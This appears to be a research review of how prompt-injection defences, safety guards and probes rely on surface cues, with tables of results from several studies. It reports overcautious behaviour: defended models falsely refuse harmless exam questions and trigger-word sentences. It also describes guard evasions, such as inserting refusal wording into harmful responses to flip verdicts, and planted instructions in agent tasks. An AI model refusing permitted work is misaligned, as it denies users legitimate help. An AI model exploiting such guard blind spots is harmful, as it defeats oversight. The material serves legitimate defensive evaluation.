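*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests three possible shortcuts. Most of its experiments concern main models (Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injections. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and ignore any in the part for outside data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer good responses to bad ones when a prompt contains an injection.

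**Position.** The researchers put two unrelated harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. The questions came from MMLU (many school and professional subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition mathematics). The table gives refusal rates in % for the first and second question.

| Model | MMLU, first | MMLU, second | GPQA, first | GPQA, second |
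|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 74.0 |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because the prompt format put the second question in a separate input field. StruQ teaches a model to ignore instructions in that field, so the missing answers may be intended behaviour. The Mistral results are much better evidence of a position shortcut because the format kept both questions in the user's message and the effect was still large. In a test with five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered far less often from the second question on.

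The researchers asked models to judge whether prompts were injections, using ordinary harmless prompts and 113 harmless NotInject sentences that each contain three trigger words. The original Llama 3 falsely refused 2.2% of the ordinary prompts and 7.1% of the NotInject sentences. Its false refusals rose more with StruQ (from 0.7% to 12.4%) and SecAlign (from 0% to 15.9%). For Mistral, they rose from 11.0% to 15.0% with StruQ and stayed near zero with SecAlign.

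The paper's headline claim is that a single trigger word causes an increase of up to 50%, but that figure comes from sentences with three trigger words, tested on an external guard, Lakera Guard. The researchers also describe a controlled version of the test that inserts either a trigger word or a random technical term into the same prompt. They state that the technical terms had no such effect but give no figures for them.

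**Topic.** The researchers expected fine-tuned models to do worse on subjects absent from the defence's training data. Average accuracy on the three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. But three of these four lower figures match the averages from the two-question prompts, so they seem to measure the position effect again. Accuracy fell much less when a question came first. On MMLU, Llama 3 with StruQ got 60% of first questions right but only 5% of second questions, while the original model got 68% of first questions right. The test also has no questions on familiar topics for comparison, so it provides little evidence of a topic shortcut.

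Only the trigger-word test covers external guards, and its effect is larger there than in the fine-tuned models. The position results may not carry over to guards, which give a label and do not have to answer each question. Lek and colleagues found a different position effect in several guards, whose performance fell when the decisive words came early in a long prompt and harmless filler followed.

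### Caution or a shortcut?

Some operators, such as a bank, may intend these false alarms because they would rather block some harmless questions than let an attack through. The false positive rate alone doesn't show whether a guard's false alarms come from such caution. A guard that flags 20% of harmless sentences could be cautious about whole types of request, or it could be reacting to a few words.

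Replacing the trigger word in a harmless sentence can show whether a guard flags the sentence because of that word or because of a preference for caution about such requests. The replacement is an ordinary word that leaves the request equally harmless, such as "Can I dismiss this warning?" for "Can I ignore this warning?" A preference for caution applies equally to both versions. Suppose two guards each flag 60 of 300 harmless sentences with trigger words. If the first flags the same 60 after the replacement, the words have no effect on its decisions. If the second flags only 6, its false positive rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the trigger words account for that drop of 18 percentage points.

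The closest published test is in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, which removed the trigger words from the NotInject sentences that contain three of them. The table gives false positive rates as percentages.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless text | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
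| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The researchers take this as evidence that trigger words drive the refusals. That is true for ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, where removing the words eliminated more than half of the false alarms. For the other three models, more than 80% of the false alarms remained. Lakera Guard's false alarm rate was 49 points higher on these sentences than on ordinary text, but removing the words lowered it by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else about the sentences. Prompt Guard 2's rate was only 4 points higher than on ordinary text, but removing the words lowered it by 10 points, so the comparison with ordinary text understates their effect.

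Replacing words is better than deleting them, because deletion can leave a broken sentence. A third version with a different word replaced would show how much any edit changes the result. Comparing scores as well as labels also helps, because a low threshold puts more sentences near the boundary, where a tiny change in score can flip the label.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that detectors can give harmless prompts very high scores, so a cautiously low threshold does not fully explain the false alarms, and raising it slightly would not remove them all. They trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security and AI. One training run of the best detector gave 32% of these prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. None of the three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 on ordinary test data while flagging 10% or less of the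 harmless prompts from public sources.

Caution is still a plausible explanation in some cases. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which may explain some of its false alarms on PHTest. An operator might even want a word-based rule, for example in a shopping assistant whose customers have no reason to mention a system prompt.

The reverse comparison keeps the sensitive words and changes the intent. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a guard without task-specific training still gave a risk score above 0.88 when the wording changed to a harmless enquiry. The paper's own guard gave 0.003 for harmless enquiries and 0.992 for attacks. Developers can use such pairs for training as well as testing.

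### Cues in the test sentences

GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote NotInject, InjecGuard's extra training sentences and most of CAPTURE. A guard trained on similar text can learn its style and do well on these tests, but still flag harmless text elsewhere because it contains trigger words. Kholkar and Ahuja trained detectors on CAPTURE's data for three of the assistants, and the detectors flagged at most about 2% of the harmless test prompts from the same pipeline. They flagged 21% of the prompts in NotInject, even though their training data contained NotInject's trigger words.

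Shire and Kim measured this problem. Their test set has 600 harmless prompts written for the purpose and 872 that a topic filter selected from public datasets, mostly the chat log LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then added 419 purpose-written harmless prompts to the training data, none of them in the test set. The table shows the false positive rates (in %) of two detectors before and after this addition, averaged over five training runs.

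| Detector | Purpose-written, before | Purpose-written, after | Public, before | Public, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| DistilBERT | 48.4 | 1.2 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

A developer who tested only on purpose-written prompts would conclude that the false alarms were gone. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference to results on the public test prompts. Mislabelled attacks can't explain the remaining false alarms, since only 3 of 200 test prompts checked were not clearly harmless.

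Instruction-like phrasing, such as "act as a", explains part of the result. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts with such phrasing and 25% of the others. The prompts' source also mattered, even after Shire and Kim accounted for phrasing. Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini had reworded all the harmless training prompts from public datasets, so original human wording may have differed from the training examples. But DistilBERT flagged no more than about 1% of harmless medical and financial texts from outside sources, so unfamiliar wording alone is not enough to cause false alarms.

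A practical test uses harmless sentences with trigger words from at least two sources, including real traffic, and keeps one source entirely out of training. Comparing the real sentences with matched versions that differ only in the trigger words then shows how much those words affect the guard's decisions. The results should be reported alongside recall on attacks at the same threshold, because a guard that flags nothing would pass any test of harmless text.

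## Change the wording and keep the meaning

Replacing a trigger word in a harmless sentence is one example of controlled editing, in which the tester changes one property of a text and compares the guard's verdicts on the two versions. Unlike a comparison between datasets, this can show that the edit caused any difference in the verdicts, provided nothing else about the text changed.

An edit can change the cue but keep the harm, for example by rephrasing a harmful command as a question. A guard that judges harm should give both versions the same verdict. If an edit instead removes the harm and keeps the cue, as when a request for bomb-making instructions becomes a request for a bread recipe in the same sentence form, the verdict should change. Edits often alter more than the tester intended, so a careful test also includes a control edit of about the same size that affects neither the cue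 nor the harm.

### Probes trained on two datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of edit to test probes in *False Sense of Security*. Like earlier researchers, they trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using a language model's last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

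They then tested probes on datasets that were not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes flagged in each new dataset, for three of the seven language models. Dolly contains harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones.

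| Language model | Harmful training set | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

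Across all seven models, recall on AdvBench never exceeded 43.4%. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A result below chance suggests that a probe relies on a cue that is more common in harmless prompts than in harmful ones in the new data, whereas difficult prompts could bring a probe down to chance.

The form of the prompts could be that cue. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions that Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write for their jailbreak tests, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe could separate the two datasets by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless, the reverse of the pattern in WildGuardMix. It would then classify most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, because their requests are mostly commands, and some of the many questions in Dolly as harmful. Wang and colleagues did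 not test this explanation.

When each label comes from a single dataset, anything that distinguishes the two datasets also predicts the label. Fomin's probe on the same Llama model was trained on many datasets, and it caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. (HarmBench was still in the training data for the AdvBench test, which probably helped.) The low recall in the table is therefore good evidence against training on two datasets, but weaker evidence against probes in general.

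Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same pairs of datasets. A naive Bayes classifier judges a text only by how typical each word, or each run of two or three words, is of the two classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. Any developer can repeat this check with little compute. If counting words works about as well as the guard on a test set, a high score on that set is no evidence that the guard does anything more sophisticated.

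But the comparison does not show that the probes use the same words, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every label for different reasons, as the classifiers of stars and moons could. Some of the words may also be real evidence of harm.

### Harmless content in the same sentence form

The edits provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions with different sentence structures. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

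| Language model | Harmful dataset | Original data | Harmless content, same form | Harmless content, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

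All the edited prompts are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. An accuracy of 24.4% means the probe flagged 75.6% of the harmless prompts. After rephrasing, it flagged 17.3%. Across all the datasets in this experiment, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the prompts that had harmless content in the original form.

Removing the harm left most verdicts unchanged, while changing the form of the harmless prompts reversed most of them. This is good evidence that the probes react to form, but it doesn't show that they react only to form, because Wang and colleagues report no results for harmful prompts in a new form. If the probes missed those too, form would explain nearly everything they do, but if they still caught them, the probes would be using content as well. Without those results, we also can't rule out that GPT-4o's rephrasing makes any text look harmless to the probes. Alpaca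 was written by a language model, so a probe could have learned to associate a language model's style with the harmless label.

Two features of the test probably increased the number of false alarms. The scores on the edited HarmBench prompts are all multiples of half a percentage point, so Wang and colleagues probably tested edited versions of all 200 prompts. If so, most of the originals were in the training data, and the probes were scoring near copies of texts they were trained to flag. GPT-4o also had instructions to choose harmless words that sound like the harmful ones. One example in those instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", and a probe may react oddly to such unnatural phrases.

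The highest false alarm rate, 92%, comes from JailbreakBench and may have another cause. Wang and colleagues list JailbreakBench as a harmful dataset, but it has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and their scores fit a set of 200. If they included the harmless half, they trained the probes to flag harmless prompts. A perfect judge of harm would then have scored only about 86% against the labels in the original data. The probes scored at least 98.6%, which would show that they recognise the dataset rather than harm.

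Wang and colleagues also report that probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process, and they attribute this to trigger words. But every XSTest prompt is a question, and they give no false positive rate for ordinary questions, although two of their harmless datasets consist of questions. Without that baseline, as with the over-defence tests, we can't tell how much of the high rate is due to the words and how much to the question form.

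Changing the classifier did not help much. Logistic regression and a small neural network also scored only about 23% to 30% on harmless content in the original form. But when Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can evidently tell these datasets apart, so the information exists somewhere in their computation. Asking them about the edited prompts would have been a better test, but Wang and colleagues give no results for it.

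David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined the two approaches. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input, and they trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUC for HarmBench, when held out of training, from about 0.81 to 0.91. On average over nine datasets, asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B helped nearly as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that their probe detects harm itself. They compared every harmful dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a probe that recognised the pool's style could score well.

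### Attacks and their clean twins

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a way to remove an attack without having a language model rewrite the text. They studied probes that monitor AI agents for planted instructions. Using the AgentDojo test suite, they ran each task with and without an attack. This paired every attack with the same moment of the same task without the planted text. In most pairs, nothing else in the prompt differs.

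The researchers also edited the planted text. One version kept the formatting but replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice, and another kept the request but removed the formatting. A third replaced all of the planted text with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Researchers usually take the harmless examples for training and testing such probes from other moments in attacked runs. In that test, the probes had an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00, and a classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached 0.91 to 0.98. Results on the edited cases were very different. The table shows the median percentage of cases the probes flagged across six language models, for applications in the training data and for new ones.

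| Test case | Correct verdict | Known applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request without formatting | Flag | 98 | 95 |
| Clean twin | Pass | 80 | 70 |
| Harmless notice with the attack's formatting | Pass | 98 | 94 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | Pass | 90 | 82 |

Despite these false alarms, the probes usually scored attacks higher than clean twins, with a median AUC of 0.87 in known applications and 0.90 in new ones. The classifier with seven numbers reached only 0.65 to 0.75 in this comparison. The probes had therefore learned something about the attacks, but they had also learned position and formatting cues that pushed most harmless cases over the threshold.

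The same could be true of the probes in *False Sense of Security*. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show whether the original prompts still scored higher than the harmless versions.

### Refusal wording in harmful responses

The probes above use prompts or tool outputs, but guards that judge responses can use refusals as a cue. WildGuardMix labels every refusal of a harmful prompt as harmless, which is reasonable because a real refusal does no harm. But of the 10,635 other responses to harmful prompts, 8,341 are labelled harmful. A rule that labels every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would therefore be right on 89% of all responses to harmful prompts.

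*When Refusal Looks Safe* also includes counts for GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guards. Only 114 of its 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful, and the same rule would be right 93% of the time.

The method that produced WildGuardMix's responses explains the pattern. Rao and colleagues told language models either to refuse or to comply, had GPT-4 label the results, and re-sorted any response that did not match its intended type. This gives clear examples of both types, but none that use refusal wording and then provide the harmful content anyway. A guard trained on this data never has to learn that a harmful response can contain refusal wording.

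*When Refusal Looks Safe* tests whether guards rely on the wording by inserting a short refusal at the start of harmful responses and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. It uses three refusals, with three unrelated or neutral sentences as controls. This edit is much cleaner than a rewrite by GPT-4o because it keeps all the harmful content word for word.

The table shows the results for the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. The two middle columns give the percentage of all 282 for which at least one of the three insertions changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The last column divides the refusal figure by recall, which gives the share of originally caught responses that the guard then missed.

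| Guard | Recall before editing | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control sentence | Share of caught responses lost to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 56 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 29 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 12 |
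| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 8 |

WildGuard's result is hard to explain without a shortcut. Adding a refusal changed its verdict on 37.72% of the harmful responses, while adding a control sentence changed it on only 0.71%, so extra text alone had almost no effect. WildGuard had originally caught only about two thirds of the harmful responses, so adding a refusal reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

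The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. A fragment of one refusal changed 4.6% of the verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21.4%. On the test set of NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, a refusal at the end of the response changed 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts, slightly more than one at the start (54.8%), but the control figures cover only the start.

A simpler explanation may be that the guard mistakes the edited response for a refusal. WildGuard's separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal makes it possible to check this. In 62% of the cases where an inserted refusal changed WildGuard's harm verdict, its refusal verdict changed too. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was only 19%. A guard can therefore label a response harmless because of the refusal wording even when it correctly classifies the response as complying with the request. The researchers later reduced the effect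 by disabling small parts of the guards' networks.

### Does varied training data prevent the shortcut?

The two Nemotron guards at the bottom of the table were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Inserted refusals changed about 5% of their verdicts, hardly more than control sentences did. *When Refusal Looks Safe* links this small effect to how NVIDIA built the dataset.

For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had an early Mistral model respond to potentially harmful prompts, and it complied with many of them. To make up for the shortage of refusals, they had Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 safe responses, about 30% of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-response pairs. Some of these decline directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, or move the conversation to a safer topic.

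Greater variety could plausibly weaken the shortcut, because a guard can no longer identify most safe responses by a few stock phrases. But Ghosh and colleagues label refusals as safe too, so the added responses don't help break the link between refusal wording and the harmless label, and might even strengthen it. Nobody has published how many refusals in Aegis 2.0 are labelled harmful, which would show whether the dataset contains the examples that WildGuardMix lacks.

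The guards in the table also differ in base model, size and output format, and some write out their reasoning before the verdict. Size alone seems to matter, since the smaller version did worse than the larger one in all three families with two sizes. Qwen3Guard 8B, whose training data is not public, missed about as small a share of the responses it had originally caught after the rewording as the two Nemotron guards did. The comparison is therefore consistent with the idea that training on varied safe responses helps, but does not establish it.

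A direct test would be to train the same base model on three versions of WildGuardMix: the original, one that adds varied safe responses, and one that adds harmful responses beginning with a refusal. Repeating the insertion test on each trained model would show which change to the data matters.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Inserting a sentence is easy to control, but many cues, such as question form, can only be changed by rewriting the text. The difficulty then is keeping the meaning the same.

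Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guards on paraphrased responses. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the original responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language towards groups of people. The same model wrote the paraphrases and classified which ones kept the meaning. When a guard had rated the original safe with high confidence, a paraphrase changed the rating in fewer than 1% of cases. When it had rated the original unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase changed the rating in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard.

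Part of the second result may be correct behaviour, because some rewrites may have changed the meaning. On a benchmark where people rated how similar sentences were, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model that rewrites a toxic response may also soften it, and a guard should then change its verdict. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is narrower and sounds like ordinary security advice, and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. In another, a formal sentence about people returning to their "national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", a familiar xenophobic slogan, and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

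The percentages may also be based on few sentences. Llama Guard's 8-billion-parameter version changed its verdict in exactly 50% of the confidently unsafe cases and 83.33% of the ambiguous ones. Two out of four and five out of six, for example, would give those figures. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the counts next to these rates.

Their comparison of refusals is easier to interpret. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The two sentences don't mean exactly the same thing, but both are plainly harmless. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score, and replacing only that word would test this.

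### UNMASK's edits

All these tests began with a cue that a researcher had thought of. UNMASK, the program by Ravuru and Srivastava in which a language model proposes cues as lines of code, can also test whether a classifier uses them. It does so in four steps:

1. Look at texts that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts. If the classifier gives these texts the cue's label no more often than it does texts without the cue, drop the cue.
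2. Have GPT-4o remove the cue from a text with as few changes as possible, while keeping the correct label.
3. Run the line of code to confirm that the cue is gone, and have another language model judge the label without seeing the intended one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
4. Compare the classifier's probability for the cue's label before and after the edit. The cue counts as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and unlikely to be chance.

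A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. These checks are considerably better than Qwen's filter for paraphrases, though they come from a single reviewer.

In MNLI sentence pairs, removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability for "follows" by about 11 to 15 points. This confirmed the earlier finding by McCoy and colleagues that BERT relies on word overlap, without anyone having to suggest overlap as a cue. RoBERTa did not use three cues that BERT used, all involving negations or absolute words such as "never".

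The test did not confirm that either model uses the strongest cue in that data, the pairing of words such as "always" and "never", but it was too weak to show that the models ignore it. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed cues. With only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

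Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers of film reviews, whose cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 cues they could test had a detectable effect. When an edit removed "terrible" but kept the review negative, the classifier still correctly recognised it as negative from the other words.

By contrast, all ten cues, including mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, had large effects on the toxic-comment classifiers trained on CivilComments. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. An insult is often the reason a comment is toxic, so relying on it is not necessarily a shortcut. The edits show whether a classifier uses a cue, but a person has to judge whether the classifier should use it. GPT-4o also removed several cues at once when a comment contained more than one,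 which can exaggerate the effect of each. When it removed them one at a time, nine of the ten still had an effect on BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava have not tried UNMASK on a guard model, and the closest they have come is their test on CivilComments. They also ran the first part of the program, which only looks for correlations, on the safety section of RewardBench 2. Apologetic wording strongly predicted the preferred response there, and 89% of the responses that contained it were preferred. This resembles the refusal pattern in WildGuardMix, but they did not test whether any model relies on such wording.

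A trial would not cost much. Finding the cues and producing the edits for MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees, and the test needs only the guard's scores. The program would need a change for refusals, because it tests a cue by removing it, and a refusal without its refusal wording is often empty. A tester would have to insert the cue into harmful responses instead, with control sentences for comparison.

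## Build training data in which cues do not predict the label

When tests have shown which cues a guard relies on, the developer can change the training data so that each cue is about equally common in harmful and harmless texts. A guard that uses the cue then does no better than guessing, so training favours other evidence. This works only for cues that have nothing to do with harm. Spreading insults evenly over both classes, for example, would teach a guard to ignore real evidence of toxicity.

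### One cue at a time

In dataset A from the invented example near the start, 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones open by telling the model to play a character. Deleting prompts until both classes have the same size and the same share of role-play would leave at most 300 of the 2,000. The developer can keep all 2,000 by adding a role-play opening to 850 of the plain harmless prompts, so that 900 prompts in each class have one.

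Suppose 800 of the harmless prompts in the same dataset contain a question, but only 100 of the harmful ones do, and the developer leaves this second cue unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with role-play | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless prompts with role-play | 50 | 900 |
| Harmful prompts with a question | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts with a question | 800 | 800 |
| Accuracy of "flag role-play" | 92.5% | 50% |
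| Accuracy of "flag anything without a question" | 85% | 85% |

The role-play rule no longer predicts the label, but the question rule predicts it as well as before and is now the best shortcut available. A guard retrained on this data may learn the question rule instead.

Two cues can also predict the label together when neither does so alone. Suppose half the prompts in each class have role-play and half have a question, but harmful prompts always have both or neither, while harmless prompts have exactly one. Each cue is equally common in both classes, but the combination determines every label. The repair can also introduce a new cue. If a language model writes all 850 new openings, its phrasing may distinguish the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, whose openings came from jailbreak templates.

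### HaloGuard's pipeline

HaloGuard's developers, at the company Astroware AI, tried to balance many cues at once in a training set of about 1.26 million prompts. Language models wrote most of it from a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, describes the main steps:

1. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary topics such as programming, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent requests most like it. Under arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and one of the innocent lookalikes is forensic work on fires.
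2. They showed the generating model a real prompt as a style example (an anchor) and asked for a harmful prompt and a harmless twin in the same call. Both were supposed to inherit the anchor's tone and length.
3. They assigned prompts to length bands, corrected for the model's tendency to write too much, and protected very short, fragmentary prompts.
4. A second pass rewrote some of the prompts to make them sound less like generated text.
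5. They wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory. The build fails if one is missing.
6. They applied the same disguises to both classes. These include more than 60 attack patterns, such as role-play and claims of authority, and mechanical changes, such as Base64 encoding. Some prompts got both kinds, so that combinations would not predict the label either.
7. They translated both the harmful prompts and their counterparts into 46 languages besides English.

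In the finished dataset, 35% of the prompts are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular harm, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

Step 5 produces paired counterfactuals, which are two texts with similar topics and vocabulary but different intent, one harmful and one harmless. An invented pair would be "How can I read my partner's messages without being noticed?" and "How can I notice if my partner is reading my messages?" They share nearly all their words, so telling them apart depends on who is doing what to whom. The idea comes from earlier research on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. One reason to train on both texts in a pair is that, as *HaloGuard 1.0* recounts, classifiers in that research trained on the original texts failed on versions edited to reverse the label, and classifiers trained on the edited versions failed on the originals.

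The one-to-one rule holds for subcategories, not for individual prompts. If each of the 155,769 harmless twins in the source pool were linked to its own harmful prompt, 311,538 records would have a link to a partner, but only 231,231 do.

The counterparts may also contain their own cues. Each one approaches its topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or detection, and its specification lists four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or datasets. If those features carry over into the prompts, harmless prompts will tend to sound scholarly and mention institutions, which an attacker can easily imitate. The attack patterns in step 6 include educational and research pretexts, which should weaken this cue. A word count comparing the two halves of the pairs would show how much of it remains, but *HaloGuard 1.0* does not include one.

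### HaloGuard's results

The 0.8-billion-parameter guard reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best of the eight other open guards compared, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0. HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter version averaged about 92. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives this larger version's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

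Some of the anchors come from the training splits of the datasets behind these benchmarks. The developers excluded the test splits, but a guard can still learn a dataset's style, and perhaps its labelling habits, from its training split. The table shows F1 scores for the smaller guard.

| Benchmark | Anchors from the same dataset | HaloGuard 0.8B | Best other open guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | None listed | 83.7 | 81.0 |
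| SimpleSafetyTests | None listed | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | None listed | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Aegis | Yes | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 75.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 95.9 | 88.9 |

HaloGuard's two large leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which both have anchors. Its WildGuardTest score is surprisingly high given that the test set's annotators agreed only moderately, and familiarity with WildGuard's labels could help explain it. But anchors do not guarantee a lead, since HaloGuard trails on Aegis, which also has them. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags everything would score 100 on them. OpenAI Moderation is the only benchmark with harmless prompts and no listed anchors, and HaloGuard leads there by 2.7 points.

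No ablation isolates the effect of any of these steps. That would require retraining the guard with one step left out, such as the counterparts or the length correction. Comparing HaloGuard's scores with those of other guards can't isolate the effects either, because the guards also differ in base model, amount of data and policy. Retraining the smaller guard should take little compute, since its original training took eight hours on two H100 chips.

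The developers also built a good test of whether the guard detects intent, but they report no results from it. They put each harmful prompt, its counterpart and all disguised or translated versions of both into the same split, so the test split has pairs on ideas that do not appear in the training split. A guard that gives both prompts in a pair the same label gets no pairs fully right, and random guessing gets a quarter of them fully right.

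### Hindi and Thai after the script repair

HaloGuard's developers translated both the harmful and the benign halves of their data after non-Latin script had become a cue for harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this only partly fixed the problem. The table shows the smaller guard's false positive rates by language group.

| Language group | False positive rate | Harmful share of the group's training prompts |
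|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 27.7% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% |

The technical report compares these rates with the 4.3% from the English benchmarks, which makes every group look bad. Three of the five groups do about as well as English in the same table, or better. Chinese and Arabic script no longer seem to cause extra false alarms, so the repair probably worked for them. The problem with the last two groups must have some other cause.

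Each of these two rates probably comes from a single language. The overall averages match those for PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, and the group figures give those averages only if Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. Most of PolyGuardPrompts is translated from WildGuardMix. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the benchmark as fully out-of-distribution, but the paper's list of anchor sources includes 49,550 WildGuard records.

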